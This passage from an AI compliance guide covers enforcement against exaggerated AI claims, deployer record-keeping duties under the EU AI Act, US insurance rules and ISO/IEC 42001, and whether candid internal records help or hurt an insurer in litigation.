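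The FTC started more than a dozen cases about exaggerated AI claims in 2025, according to Fleischaker (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, which the FTC holds to the same standards as consumer advertising. In several cases, it also charged vendors that had supplied others with deceptive marketing material. Fleischaker includes sales pitches and responses to customer questions among the materials that can create this liability. A software company should therefore check a developer's claim before repeating it to its own customers in a questionnaire answer.

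False claims about an AI service can be expensive even for companies that aren't AI developers. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other marketing firms to pay a total of $930,000. The firms had advertised an AI service that they said listened to conversations through people's smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service didn't use voice data and that consumers hadn't agreed to it.

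Listed companies also have to consider investors. Global Investigations Review's *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (2025) cites the SEC's March 2024 case against Delphia, an investment adviser, as an early example of enforcement against "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does or how much the company uses it. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief says its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. If the insurer had shares listed in New York, a claim of "proven safe AI" in its annual report would need to be as well supported as a claim about its profits.

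Naming the vendor makes a claim more honest, but "According to the developer, the model is 97% accurate" can still mislead customers if the insurer knows that the figure is for a different task. The safest public claims are about the insurer's own conduct, as long as it does what it says. EU law also bans misleading claims to consumers, which matters for a Dublin insurer advertising in Ireland, where the FTC has little role.

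### What deployers have to keep

Several laws and standards require records of how a deployer uses AI, and entries from the ten-field record can form part of those records. No general law requires a business to keep the ten-field record itself.

The EU AI Act puts record-keeping duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

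- use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it works;
- assign competent people, with enough authority and support, to oversee it;
- suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk;
- report a serious incident immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the October 2026 update to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Article 26 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Older guides, including IAPP's article, still give the outdated date of August 2, 2026.

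Article 26 probably won't cover the insurer's tool even then, because Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home or motor claims. If the insurer used the same model to rank job applicants, Article 26 would almost certainly apply. Banks and insurers covered by Article 26 must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

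The six-month rule can conflict with short retention periods. A cloud platform may delete prompts and outputs after 30 days, as the insurer's does. A deployer of a high-risk system should find out which logs would be deleted with them and save its own copies where data protection law allows. IAPP's article says most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

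US insurance regulators ask more directly about vendors. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance expects every insurer licensed in the state to have a written programme for its use of AI, including AI that it buys. In an investigation, the regulator may ask for records of the checks an insurer made before using another company's AI, and of its monitoring and audits since. The bulletin closely follows a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which 24 states had adopted by May 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*.

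A company must keep several kinds of record to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The first two columns below follow the consultancy Advisera's *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents*. The third lists what the insurer could file if it sought certification.

| Clause | Required record | What the insurer could file |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | Results of the risk assessment | Evidence grades and remaining risks |
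| 8.3 | Results of the risk treatment | Its own controls and the signed amendment |
| 8.4 | Results of the impact assessment | Its estimate of how many claimants could receive a wrong decision |
| 9.1 | Results of monitoring | The morning test log and the weekly correction rate |
| 9.2 and 9.3 | Internal audits and management reviews | An audit of a sample of entries; minutes of the board's review |
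| 10.2 | Failures and corrective action | What it did after a review trigger |

Advisera says a company must document all the controls it adopts from the annex to ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't required under ISO 27001, the older information security standard. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows separate guidance on suppliers, customers and dividing responsibilities between them. NIST links the parts on suppliers and responsibilities to its own advice on planning for failures in other companies' AI. The insurer's entry on incident notice would be useful evidence here because it records which company must tell which about a fault.

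### Do candid records create evidence against the company?

Lawyers sometimes advise companies to write down as little as possible about known weaknesses. For example, if a claimant sued the insurer over a wrongly refused claim, and the claimant's lawyer found the entry in which the insurer gave its own arrangements a zero, the lawyer would certainly show it to the judge.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer, illustrates the danger. The plaintiffs say the company used nH Predict, a program from its affiliate naviHealth, to deny people care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions, and the court hasn't yet ruled on that question.

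In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth on March 9 to name the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over documents and communications about the board's oversight of the program. UnitedHealth said it began using the program in July 2019, but the court extended part of the search back to January 2017 because changes in the company's practices could be relevant. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* (2026) reported that the company was still processing nearly 10,000 documents from earlier periods.

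The order didn't require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code or the data and rules behind it, and the court refused a request for internal investigations into the company's other algorithms. But an insurer can't safely assume that its AI committee's minutes will stay private.

The case is a weaker argument for keeping no record than it first appears, because the order covered communications as well as formal records. A company without a proper file would still have had to hand over its emails, and the other side can then build its account from whatever staff wrote in a hurry.

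The surviving claims in the lawsuit also depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The lawsuit did not start with a candid record. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court allowed the search because the plaintiffs' case depended on whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises. A company worried about this kind of case should begin by checking what it has told its customers. For the Dublin insurer, that means checking whether a handler approves each letter.

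Another reason to keep records is that regulators may ask for them. An insurer in Wisconsin can't give its regulator a record of its checks on a vendor if it didn't keep one. The records it provides may get some confidentiality. At a meeting in December 2025, the NAIC (2025) heard that regulators' new tool for evaluating insurers' AI now specifies that answers are confidential to the extent provided by the examination or other legal authority used to request them. This doesn't necessarily keep the insurer's own files out of a lawsuit.

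A good record can also help the company's defence, because it is much better evidence of care than a manager's memory three years later. If the claimant's lawyer produces the zero from October 14, the insurer can point to the November 9 amendment and show that no live claim went through the tool before then.

The defence works only if the company acted. If a file identifies a serious gap and the company then gives approval with no controls or explanation, the file could be worse than having none. But leaving the gap out wouldn't protect the claimants and could mislead the board and the auditor. The company should fix the gap, limit the use or record why it accepts the risk.

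The lawyers are right that staff should write carefully. Staff should record facts, such as "The developer's notice doesn't cover us," and avoid guesses like "we're probably breaking the law," since the writer may not know. They should ask a lawyer that question separately, because legal privilege can protect a request for legal advice but usually doesn't protect an ordinary business record just because a lawyer received a copy. The company should also decide in advance how long to keep its records, and stop deleting relevant ones as soon as it expects a lawsuit.
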